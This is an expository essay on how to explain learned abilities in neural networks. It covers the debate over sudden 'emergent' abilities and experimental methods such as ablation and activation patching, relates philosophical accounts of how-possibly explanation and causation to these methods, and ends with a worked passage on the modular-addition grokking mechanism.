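# How-possible explanations of learned capabilities in neural networks

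## Networks, training and what counts as a capability

Artificial neural networks are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights. People design the general form of the function, and an automatic procedure called training then sets the weights by correcting them a little at a time over many examples. Networks made this way can translate, do arithmetic and write computer code, though usually nobody wrote rules for translation or arithmetic into them. People therefore ask how such abilities are possible. One kind of answer describes a mechanism, meaning the parts of the trained network that work together to produce the ability. Another identifies something the ability depended on, such as a particular sort of training text. Roughly, the first gives a sufficient condition, which guarantees the ability, and the second gives a necessary condition, without which the ability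 would not occur.

### A network and its recipe

A network small enough to read in full makes the vocabulary concrete. This one takes two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, and outputs the larger:

$$\text{output} = \max(0, a) + \max(0, b - a)$$

The network has two internal units. The copying unit holds $a$, and the difference unit holds $b - a$, or zero if that is negative. For the inputs 3 and 7, the units hold 3 and 4, which add up to 7. For 7 and 3, they hold 7 and 0, which also add up to 7. The six weights are the multipliers. For example, the difference unit multiplies $a$ by −1 and $b$ by 1 before adding them. With other weights, the same formula would compute something else.

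How do the weights get their values? Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break the process into four ingredients, which together make up the training recipe. The architecture is the form of the function with the weights left blank. The data are the examples, here pairs of numbers with the right answers. The objective is a formula for how bad the network's outputs are on those examples, and its value is the loss. The learning rule changes the weights to bring the loss down, typically like this:

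$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and the gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly. The rule moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training usually starts from random weights. A number called the seed fixes the random draws, and two runs that differ only in the seed can end with different abilities.

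Most arguments about surprising abilities concern language models, which are usually trained to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The objective has no separate term for grammar or arithmetic, so learning either reduces the loss only insofar as it helps the network predict text.

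The standard architecture for this is the transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, describe it in terms of a shared running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. For each token in the input the network keeps a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers works on these lists in turn. Every layer contains several attention heads and one feed-forward block, or MLP. Each of them reads the running vector and adds its result back in, so that after $\ell$ layers the vector is a plain sum:

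$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

where $h_0$ encodes the input token itself. (The formula leaves out some rescaling between the steps.)

An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each position, the head scores the available positions and brings in information from each in proportion to its score. The table of scores, called the head's attention pattern, shows where the information comes from. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by weights, applies a simple nonlinear step such as the $\max(0, \cdot)$ above, and multiplies by weights again. The toy network is a tiny MLP. After the last layer, the network turns the running vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

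Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, internal value and gradient, and they attribute the difficulty of explaining networks to complexity rather than opacity. The toy network is easy to explain because it has only six weights. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion, and a printout of them would not show how it adds.

The training recipe does not determine which solution a network learns either. Suppose someone trains the toy architecture on pairs of numbers and it reaches a perfect score. It may have learned the formula above, or it may have learned $\max(0, b) + \max(0, a - b)$, which starts from the other number and gives the same answers. Nothing in the architecture, data or objective favours one over the other. As Barez and colleagues write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In large networks,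 single units often respond to several unrelated things, so even inspecting the network may not reveal which solution training found.

### Saying what a network can do

Before asking how a network does something, one has to say what it does, and this is harder than it looks. A capability is reliable success at a specified kind of task over a specified range of inputs. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, give a version precise enough to test. They fix a distribution of questions $Q$, a distribution of prompts $P$ (the instructions and worked examples that surround a question) and a scoring rule $m$. A model $M$ has the capability when

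$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \ge \tau$$

In words, its average score stays clearly above a baseline $\tau$, even when the wording changes slightly. On a test with four options per question, the natural baseline is 25%, the average score from guessing.

If any of these changes, so does the fact to be explained. The range of inputs is the easiest to overlook. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40 digits. Models with a single layer had perfect accuracy on the lengths that occurred in training but failed on the longer ones. Saying that these models succeeded because they had learned the general method of addition would be explaining a capability they don't have.

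How a model is prompted matters as much. Qwen1.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, scored 8.0% on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Balasubramanian and colleagues took a direction from the activations of a larger model in the same family and added it to the smaller model's activations as it ran. The score rose to 20.1%, with no retraining and no instruction to reason step by step. That is still low, but it is above the 18.2% that the instruction-tuned version of the same model scored with a step-by-step prompt. They call this kind of ability latent, as opposed to absent. Explaining an absent ability means finding what training failed to supply, while explaining a latent one means finding why the ordinary prompt did not bring it out.

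Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that a benchmark score is always an inference, because it depends on some theory of what it means to be capable at the task. The usual practice treats a score as true ability plus random error. They argue that with language models part of the error is systematic, because the phrasing of the question, the sampling settings and the surrounding text all push scores in particular directions. An unlucky sampling setting affects the whole test, so adding questions will not average out its effect.

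### Sudden abilities and the scoring rule

The scoring rule has caused the longest argument. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models scored about as well as chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' curve. In a well-known test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion weights. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the jump came at 68 billion. Taken at face value, the GPT-3 result must be explained by something that the 13-billion-weight network has and the smaller ones lack.

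Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered in 2023 that the jump might be in the marking. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* they start from a per-token probability of success, $p$, that rises smoothly with model size. If the answer is $L$ tokens long and the marker accepts only a perfect answer, the expected score is about $p^L$. For a five-digit answer, $p = 0.5$ gives a score of 3%, $p = 0.8$ gives 33% and $p = 0.95$ gives 77%. The reliability of each digit has improved in unremarkable steps while the score has gone from almost nothing to three quarters. (The formula treats errors on different digits as independent, which they admit is false but close enough.)

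They then tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same outputs by how many digits were wrong, the sudden rise became a steady one. When they kept the strict marking but used many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, the collection of tasks from which many of the claims came, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and all-or-nothing multiple choice.

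Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual progress, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss improved among small models whose scores were still flat. They doubted that this explained every jump, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks where partial credit makes no sense. Schaeffer and colleagues responded by showing that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

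The reply looks largely right for GPT-3's arithmetic. There, we need to explain only a steady rise in per-digit reliability, because the exponent accounts for the sharp rise in whole-answer accuracy. But the argument assumes that the underlying probability changes smoothly, which has to be checked in each case.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with the same text corpus, tokenisation and architecture, and plotted their scores against training loss instead of model size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on C-Eval, a Chinese counterpart, the models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option. The Brier score improved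 before the threshold, which gives some support to sceptics of emergence, although Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score does not necessarily mean a better grasp of the task. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that performance on easy and hard questions can move in opposite directions as models grow, so a flat average can hide changes in both.

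Repeating the same training run with different seeds gives sharper evidence. In the addition experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models from hundreds of seeds and found that at many sizes the results fell into two clusters, models that could handle longer sums and models that could not, with few in between. The clusters remained under a continuous measure, the loss on the worst digit of each answer. The share of runs that succeeded changed gradually with size. A researcher who trains one model per size, as almost everyone does, will see a jump wherever models of neighbouring sizes happen to fall in different clusters.

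In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of a single correct token through training, which is assumed to change smoothly in the 2023 argument. They used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated string of digits. The probability of the right digit stayed very small, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies. These are at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than one per cent of training. It happened at different times for different seeds, and in some of the smaller models it never happened.

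This doesn't refute Schaeffer and colleagues, who were writing about models of different sizes rather than the course of one training run, but it does mean that smooth change shouldn't be assumed. A smooth curve over many models also doesn't show that the individual networks changed smoothly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Sun and Wang reanalysed two public leaderboards, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But in the addition experiment, the average over seeds also rose fairly smoothly while single runs fell into one cluster or the other, and the models on a leaderboard differ in far more than their seeds.

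More recent treatments accept both effects. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) proposes separate tests for them, using continuous scores to detect the effect of scoring, and training trajectories and inspection of the network's internals to detect a real change in what it computes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires that a claimed jump survive changes of scoring rule, question subset and prompt before anyone builds on it. It seems reasonable to require the same before asking a how-possible question about the jump.

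### Three ways to experiment on a network

Ablation means removing or neutralising a component of a trained network to see what fails. If the difference unit in the toy network is set to zero, the output for the inputs 7 and 3 is still 7, but the output for 3 and 7 is incorrectly 3. The result also depends on what the experimenter puts in the component's place. A common alternative to zero is the component's average value over many inputs. If that average is 2, the network outputs 9 for 7 and 3, an error that zeroing did not cause. In a transformer, ablation means dropping one head or one MLP from the sum that makes up the running vector, or replacing its contribution with an average one.

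Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a network into another. In the toy network, the difference unit holds 4 when the inputs are 3 and 7, and 6 when they are 3 and 9. If an experimenter runs the network on 3 and 7 but overwrites the 4 with the 6, the output becomes 9, the answer for 3 and 9. Patching the copying unit instead changes nothing, because it holds 3 in both runs, so what a patch can reveal depends on which two runs the experimenter compares.

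Baherwani and colleagues used a variant in which the two runs have the same input but come from the same model just before and just after an ability appeared in training. They copied the later attention patterns into the earlier model, one head at a time, and picked out the 16 heads with the largest effect. Copying the patterns for all 16 together recovered most of the difference in performance, although the rest of the earlier model's weights were unchanged.

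In controlled retraining, the experimenter changes one ingredient of the training recipe, holds the rest fixed and trains again. For example, the experimenter could retrain the toy architecture with the same starting weights, objective and learning rule, but only on pairs in which $a$ is the larger number. A network that copies $a$ has zero loss on such data. If training produces this network, it will answer 3 when given 3 and 7, and the only difference in recipe from the successful run will be the data.

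With real models this takes a lot of compute, especially since results vary with the seed and each setting needs many runs. To see how the share of MMLU questions in the training data affects MMLU scores, Zhao and colleagues took the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomised its final attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the models scored near zero, which is worse than guessing, because they did not produce answers in the multiple-choice format. At 10% the models split into two groups, one still scoring near zero and the other scoring 25% or better. Above 20%, all 80 scored around the guessing level or higher. An experimenter with a single run at each setting could have reported that going from 5% to 10% did nothing, or that it created the ability, depending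 on the seed.

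## What a complete answer to a how-possible question contains

People who ask how a language model could have learned arithmetic usually have some reason to expect that it wouldn't. Perhaps they know that nobody gave it the rules, or that it was trained only to predict text. A good answer has to address that reason. The philosopher William Dray made this point in the 1950s about the questions historians ask.

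### The fielder and the ladder

Dray (1957), in *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, retells a magazine story. A radio announcer in Victoria, British Columbia, described a long fly ball that was going to hit high up on the centre-field fence, then said that the fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high couldn't work out how. Spectators could have told them that the fielder had run up the ladder of a scorekeeper's platform at the back of centre field.

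Dray put the listeners' question as "How could that have happened, in the light of so-and-so?" People ask this when they accept a report but hold beliefs that seem to rule it out. Many true statements about the catch would not have helped the listeners. A threatened salary cut might explain why the fielder tried so hard, but not how he reached a ball twenty feet up. The fact that professional fielders usually catch long fly balls is no help until the listeners know about the ladder, and is unnecessary afterwards.

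The ladder explains the catch because it removes the listeners' reason for thinking the catch impossible, which was that they had pictured a fielder with nothing to stand on. Dray agreed that the ladder corrects a mistake, but asked why these particular facts count as the explanation, when the listeners presumably didn't know the colour of the platform either.

Dray called this explaining how-possibly and contrasted it with explaining why-necessarily, which means showing that an event had to happen. He aimed the contrast at the covering-law model of explanation, which Hempel later stated most fully in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*. On that model, explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and particular conditions, or at least showing that they made it probable. Mentioning the ladder does neither, since the fielder could have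 run up it and dropped the ball.

Dray did not think a how-possibly answer was incomplete because it left out conditions that guaranteed the event. Someone who asks why a thing happened and hears only one or two necessary conditions can fairly ask for more, and is still asking the same question. But someone who has heard about the ladder and now wants conditions that guaranteed the catch has, in Dray's view, changed the question. Dray conceded that it always makes sense to ask why the thing had to happen after a how-possibly answer, while it makes no sense to ask how it could be so after a why-necessarily answer, but he took this asymmetry to mean only that a second question exists.

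None of this depends on human choice. Dray also imagined a regular visitor to a ski resort who hears that an avalanche has destroyed it and objects that those hills never get enough snow. An account of that year's exceptional winter answers the objection, whether or not it would have allowed anyone to predict the avalanche.

Dray also warned that many "how" questions are not how-possible questions. "How do you change a tyre?" asks for a method, and "How did Russia come to dominate Europe?" asks for the stages of a process. Dray thought that a full account of the stages would make an outcome as predictable as a full account of its causes would, and so is closer to explaining why it happened. A step-by-step description of how a network adds is also an account of stages. It may also answer the separate how-possible question by removing someone's reason for thinking that networks can't add, but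 a much shorter answer can sometimes do that.

### Will the asker be satisfied?

Hempel replied with an example in which a friend reports that a teaspoon melted in a cup of hot punch at a New Year's party. The listener asks how this could have happened, believing that metal doesn't melt at that temperature. Some metals do, including Wood's alloy, and practical jokers have spoons made of it. Hempel accepted that such questions come from the asker's beliefs. The answer must show either that some of those beliefs are false or that they never ruled the event out. If they only made the event improbable, further facts may make it less improbable. But Hempel held that the asker usually won't be satisfied with hearing about a mistake and will also want to know why the event occurred. In his view, a proper answer therefore sketches an explanation showing that the event was necessary, or at least probable.

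This seems right about what people usually want, but it doesn't show that the first answer was defective, and the teaspoon example favors Hempel's view. If the spoon was Wood's alloy and the punch was hot enough, the spoon was bound to melt, so one fact answers both questions. The ladder, however, doesn't guarantee the catch. Hempel also allowed an exception. Suppose someone believes that spilling salt always brings bad luck within three days, and asks how they could have escaped it. We can only tell them that the belief is false, because there is no further explanation of why they had no bad luck.

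The dispute over sudden abilities in machine learning raises the question of how GPT-3's arithmetic scores could jump if its reliability on each digit rose steadily. Exact-match marking, which gives credit only when every digit is correct, explains the jump. Someone can accept this as a full answer without knowing why the reliability rose. So, at least here, answering one of Dray's two questions does not answer the other.

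Hempel's reply does highlight, though, that the spectators in the baseball story knew the fielder had actually climbed the ladder. If they had known only that a ladder was there, they could have shown that the catch was possible, but not how the fielder made it.

For Hempel, whether an explanation is complete depends on how one describes the thing to be explained. In one of his examples, Freud finds that he has written an October date in his September notes, and traces the slip to a wish that a patient due in October had already come. Hempel says this explains, at best, why Freud made some slip expressing that wish, but not why he made this particular one. Claims about training data can fall short in the same way. If a model scores 80% on an exam, the presence of exam questions in its training text may explain why it scores better than guessing without explaining why it scores 80% instead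 of 40%.

### Explanations that might be true

Philosophers of biology later gave "how-possibly explanation" a different meaning, which has caused a good deal of confusion. Pearson (2018), in *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*, traces it to Robert Brandon's 1990 account of adaptation. For Brandon, a complete explanation of a trait as an adaptation needs five kinds of evidence:

- that selection acted on the trait
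- what in the environment caused the selection
- that the trait is heritable
- how the population was structured, including the flow of genes within it
- which form of the trait came first

An explanation backed by only some of this evidence is an account of how the trait possibly arose, and it becomes an account of how the trait actually arose once all of the evidence supports it.

A candidate explanation is an account that would explain the fact if it were true, but that nobody has yet shown to be the actual explanation. Persson (2012), in *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly*, distinguishes it from Dray's kind and notes that one such account is usually followed by several rivals. Dray's ladder was not a candidate explanation, because the spectators had seen the fielder on it.

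The toy network from the previous section, which outputs the larger of two numbers, shows how the two senses differ. If someone doubts that a network with two internal units and six weights could do this at all, the formula $\max(0, a) + \max(0, b - a)$ shows that it can, without any training. But for someone who has trained such a network and asks how it gets its answers, the formula is only a candidate, because training may have found the version that starts from $b$ instead. One has to look at the weights to find out.

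David Resnik, another philosopher whose work Pearson discusses, thought candidate explanations were incomplete but useful, because they suggest what to investigate next. Patrick Forber distinguished local explanations, which concern a particular population, from global ones, which use a formal model to show that some outcome is consistent with a set of assumptions. A global explanation can be complete because it only has to show consistency.

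Pearson finds this too narrow, because it leaves out everything except certain formal models. He gives the example of simple physical models that the nineteenth-century biologist Wilhelm His built to imitate animal development. Pearson argues that they can be complete answers to a different question, namely whether a general strategy of explanation suits the subject. The small networks that researchers train so that they can analyze them have a similar use. A full account of one shows that this way of explaining a learned ability can work, but not whether GPT-3 adds in the same way.

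Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, distinguishes how-actually from how-possibly explanations by what they claim. A how-actually explanation claims "$p$ because $q$", and a how-possibly explanation claims "possibly, $p$ because $q$". A model is evidence for one claim or the other. Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien (2021), in *How-possibly explanations in economics*, add that "possibly" can be epistemic, meaning the explanation fits what we know so far, or objective, meaning things could work that way regardless of what anyone knows.

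It also matters whether $p$ holds because of $q$. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, argues that a model may represent both $p$ and $q$ accurately and still only possibly explain $p$. This is a real danger in research on the insides of networks. An attention head may copy tokens, and the network may be good at repeating text, but the network may repeat text through some other mechanism.

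Brainard (2020), in *How to Explain How-Possibly*, argues that showing that something is possible does not explain how it is possible, and that a good theory should distinguish the two. On Brainard's account, a how-possibly explanation is a potential explanation of a fact that also relieves an "imaginative frustration" in the person who receives it, so that they can picture how the fact could come about.

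This fits learned capabilities well. We already know from working language models that a network trained on text can do arithmetic, yet people who have watched one do so are often as puzzled as before. But a vivid account of the wrong mechanism could relieve that puzzlement just as well, so we can't use relief to judge which candidate explanation is true.

### Means, obstacles and enabling conditions

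So far, a good answer seems to need both something that produced the capability and a reply to whatever made the capability look impossible. Cassam's *The Possibility of Knowledge* combines these in an account of how philosophers should answer questions such as "How is knowledge of the external world possible?" Cassam notes that "How do you know?" can express simple curiosity, whereas "How is it possible for you to know?" implies that there is an obstacle to knowing. The same difference holds between "How does this network add?" and "How is it possible for this network to add?"

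Cassam's answer has three levels. The first, the level of means, identifies a way of getting the knowledge, such as seeing. The second, the level of obstacles, deals with whatever seemed to prevent anyone from getting knowledge that way. If the obstacle is a requirement that nobody seems able to meet, the answer can overcome it by showing that people do meet it, or dissipate it by showing that it was never a real requirement. The third, the level of enabling conditions, explains what makes it possible for the means to work. Cassam regards this level as legitimate but optional.

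The toy network can be put through all three. Suppose the doubter says that choosing the larger of two numbers takes an if-then instruction, and the network has none. The means is the sum of the two units. The obstacle dissipates, because cutting off negative values at zero does the work of choosing: when $b$ is smaller than $a$, the difference unit holds zero and $a$ passes through alone. As for enabling conditions, training could find these weights because the examples included pairs in which $b$ was the larger number. (Cassam's enabling conditions are ones that philosophers can establish by reasoning alone. With a trained network they are mostly a matter for experiment.)

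Critics have objected that the levels overlap, because if an obstacle prompts the question, removing it should be enough, without naming a means. Cassam replies that an obstacle is an obstacle to some particular means. For example, the possibility of having the same perceptions without knowing anything about the world matters only if perception is how we are supposed to know about it. Someone who names a means but ignores the obstacle hasn't answered the question either.

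Cassam also denies that listing necessary conditions explains how something is possible. Kant is often read as offering this kind of explanation when he works out what experience of objects requires. Cassam's view can be reconciled with Dray's claim that a how-possibly answer need only mention "some previously unsuspected necessary condition", because Dray's examples all involve a condition whose apparent absence caused the puzzle. Mentioning the ladder helps because the listeners thought the fielder had nothing to stand on. GPT-3 needs electricity in order to add, but mentioning this removes no obstacle, because nobody thought it ran without any. An accurate list of everything a capability depended on can therefore fail to answer the question.

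### Necessity and sufficiency, in the network and in the recipe

The words "necessary" and "sufficient" mean one thing in experiments on a finished network and another in experiments on its training.

Take a finished network first. Let $s(M)$ be the average score of a trained network $M$ on the specified tasks, and let $\tau$ be the score that counts as having the capability. Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when one removes the component, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. For a component $S$ of a network that has the capability, this becomes:

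$$S \text{ is necessary in } M: \quad s(M_{-S}) < \tau$$

$$S \text{ is sufficient in } M: \quad s(M_{S}) \ge \tau$$

Here $M_{-S}$ is the network with $S$ neutralised, and $M_S$ is the network with everything except $S$ neutralised. Either kind of claim should also include the value that replaced the neutralised components.

Barez and colleagues give activation patching as the test of sufficiency, but it is weaker than this definition because the rest of the network still runs during the test, though on a different input. In the toy network, patching the difference unit was enough to change the answer for 3 and 7 into the answer for 3 and 9, so that unit passes. But the patch worked because the copying unit was still supplying a 3. With only the difference unit active, the network answers 6 for 3 and 9.

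For training, the definitions have to allow for differences between seeds. Let $B$ be the rest of the recipe, held fixed, and let $p$ be the share of seeds for which training produces a network with the capability. For an ingredient $I$:

$$I \text{ is necessary relative to } B: \quad p(B + I) > 0 \ \text{ but } \ p(B) = 0$$

$$I \text{ is sufficient relative to } B: \quad p(B + I) = 1$$

"Without $I$" nearly always means with something else in its place. If an experimenter deletes a tenth of the training text and adds nothing, the new model has also had less training. No finite number of runs can establish that the share of successful runs is exactly zero or one. If all 80 runs fail, the true share could still be nearly 4%.

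A recipe that doesn't specify the seed is often not sufficient for the capability it produced. For example, the runs on the mixture with 10% MMLU questions split into two groups.

Something can be necessary in the network without being necessary in the recipe, and vice versa. In a toy network that has learned $\max(0, a) + \max(0, b - a)$, the unit that computes $b - a$ is necessary, but the recipe doesn't require it because another seed may produce a formula without that unit. Conversely, training may have needed pairs in which $b$ is larger, but the finished network contains no training pairs to remove.

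### Causes as parts of one sufficient set

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, explains why one can seldom drop the phrase "relative to $B$" from those definitions. In his example, experts conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. They don't mean that the short-circuit was necessary, because an overturned oil stove could have burned the same house. Nor do they mean that it was sufficient, because there would have been no fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place.

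What they mean, according to Mackie, is that the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that was together enough for the fire. Other sets would also have been enough. Write $A$ for the short-circuit, $B$ for the inflammable material and $C$ for the sprinkler, and let the remaining letters stand for the ingredients of other possible fires. Then the fire $P$ occurs exactly when one of the sets is complete:

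$$P \iff (A \wedge B \wedge \neg C) \ \vee\ (D \wedge E \wedge F) \ \vee\ (G \wedge H \wedge I) \ \vee \dots$$

Mackie called $A$ an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. "Non-redundant" is safer than "necessary", which is a little too strong even there, as Mackie says, because something else might have replaced $A$ with the rest of the set unchanged.

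A training recipe that works is one of these sets. Suppose an experimenter retrains a model without any pages of worked sums, keeps everything else the same, and finds that the retrained model cannot add. The worked sums were then a non-redundant part of that recipe. A larger model might learn to add without them, as might a model trained by trial and error with a program that checks its answers. To show that every recipe needs worked sums, the experimenter would have to rule out every other set in the formula, but nobody has a list of those sets.

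A proof can sometimes show that a capability requires some ingredient. For example, a network with no connection from the input $b$ can't learn to output the larger of $a$ and $b$, whatever the data or learning rule. But most claims of this kind rest on retraining a few models, and they hold only for recipes like the ones tried.

Mackie adds that a question about causes is incomplete until one says which cases it compares. Someone who asks "What causes influenza?" may want to know what separates people who catch it from people who don't, and then the virus is a good answer. But the virus can't explain why only some of the people exposed to it fall ill. In the same way, worked sums in the training text may explain why one transformer can add and another can't, but they can't explain a difference between two transformers trained on the same text.

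### Two heads that do the same job

Redundancy causes the most trouble for these tests. Suppose a transformer picks whichever of two tokens, one right and one wrong, has the higher score. Two attention heads each add 4 to the right token's score, and the rest of the network gives the wrong token a score of 2.

| Heads removed | Right token's score | Wrong token's score | Answer | Probability of the right token |
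|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 2 | right | 0.998 |
| Head 1 | 4 | 2 | right | 0.88 |
| Head 2 | 4 | 2 | right | 0.88 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | wrong | 0.12 |

The network still answers correctly when an experimenter removes either head, but removing both destroys the ability, so the network needs at least one of them. An experimenter who ablates one head at a time, restoring each before trying the next, will conclude that neither matters. An experimenter who instead leaves a head out whenever the answers stay right will keep whichever of the two is tested last, so the reported circuit will depend on the order of testing.

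In Mackie's notation, with $X$ for the rest of the network, the ability is present exactly when $(H_1 \wedge X) \vee (H_2 \wedge X)$, so each head is an INUS condition. But Mackie thinks that people who say one thing caused another usually also imply that no rival sufficient set was present, and here one always is. His 1974 book has the same difficulty. According to *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, the book starts from the idea that a cause is necessary in the circumstances, meaning that the effect would not have occurred without it, but Mackie immediately concedes that this fails when an effect has more than one sufficient cause. Applied to the two heads, the idea would wrongly imply that neither contributes anything.

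Hempel treated a similar case differently. Someone heats a copper rod and stretches it at the same time, and the rod gets longer. Either heating or stretching is enough to explain why it lengthened at all, so Hempel counted two good explanations, though neither counts as a cause under the test of necessity. One needs both to explain how much the rod lengthened.

The last column of the table corresponds to the amount of lengthening. Removing one head lowers the probability of the right token from 0.998 to 0.88, so an experimenter who measures probabilities will detect each head's effect separately. But they would miss the effect of head 1 if head 2 doubled its output whenever head 1 was missing, as some heads in real language models partly do, because the probability would stay at 0.998.

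A component can also matter through its effect on both heads. Mackie gives the example of a cricketer who keeps wicket and bats well. He is injured and cannot bat, and his substitute as wicketkeeper drops a vital catch. Losing his batting or dropping the catch would have been enough to lose the match, so neither was necessary for the defeat, but the injury that led to both was. Similarly, if both heads depend on an earlier head for their information, removing the earlier head destroys the ability. Ablating heads one at a time will then identify the earlier head but miss the two that write the answer.

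The obvious remedy is to remove components in combination. A network with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs, and testing them all is feasible because each test only requires running the trained network again. Ingredients of training can be redundant too. If textbooks and forum posts each contain enough worked sums, a retrained model will still learn to add unless both are left out. Testing each combination of ingredients requires several new training runs, because results can vary with the random seed.

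## Modular addition: a mechanism stated in full

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 1. The answer is the remainder after dividing $a + b$ by a fixed whole number $P$, called the modulus. With a modulus of 113 there are only 12,769 possible sums, few enough for a small network to store the answer to every one it sees. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these sums. After about 1,400 passes through this training set, it had memorised the answers but did badly on the other 70%. At around 10,000 passes through the same set, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

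Power and colleagues first reported this delayed improvement, called grokking, in 2022. It raises two how-possible questions. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 4 comes after 3, so how could it answer sums it has never seen? And how could it improve when it already answered every training example correctly? Nanda and colleagues answered the first question by working out what the trained network computes, which also helps answer the second.

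### Adding angles

Suppose the numbers from 0 to $P-1$ sit evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and sums wrap around at $P$ because a full turn leads back to the start. The order of the numbers around the circle can vary. At frequency $k$, each number sits $k$ places further round than the one before, so the number $n$ has the angle $w_k n$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/P$.

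The network computes with the sines and cosines of these angles:

1. The embedding, a table of weights that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. Writing $x$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $y$ for the angle $w_k b$:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

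$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

3. The last weights in the network give every candidate answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(x+y)\cos(w_k c) + \sin(x+y)\sin(w_k c)$$

4. The network adds up each candidate's scores over several frequencies, and the highest total wins.

For example, let $P = 7$, $k = 1$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$. The right answer is 1, because 8 is one more than 7. The embedding supplies a cosine of −0.901 and a sine of 0.434 for the 3, and −0.223 and −0.975 for the 5. Step 2 turns these into a cosine of 0.623 and a sine of 0.782, which are the values for the number 1. The scores are then:

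| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

Step 3 is easy for a network because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ do not depend on $a$ or $b$, so they can be stored in the weights. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, while most of what a network does is multiply by fixed weights and add. Attention can provide this kind of multiplication, since a head multiplies the information at each position by the share of attention that position gets. Nanda and colleagues found that these shares rise and fall as waves in $a$ and $b$. In two of the four heads, the information had the same frequency as the shares, so the output contained the required products. The other two heads seemed only to make the embedding's waves larger.

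### Why 113 needs several frequencies

With seven numbers, the right answer leads its neighbours by 0.38. With 113, the numbers are so close together on the circle that the lead is only

$$1 - \cos(2\pi/113) \approx 0.0015$$

Choosing a different frequency doesn't help. Because 113 is prime, every frequency puts the numbers on the same 113 points in a different order, so some wrong answer is always one place from the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 is one place away, since $14 \times 8 = 112$, which is one less than 113.

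A network could make up for a small lead by multiplying all its scores by a large number. With one frequency, that number would have to be around 10,000 to match the trained network's loss on unseen sums. That loss was about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, which requires the right answer to lead by about 15.

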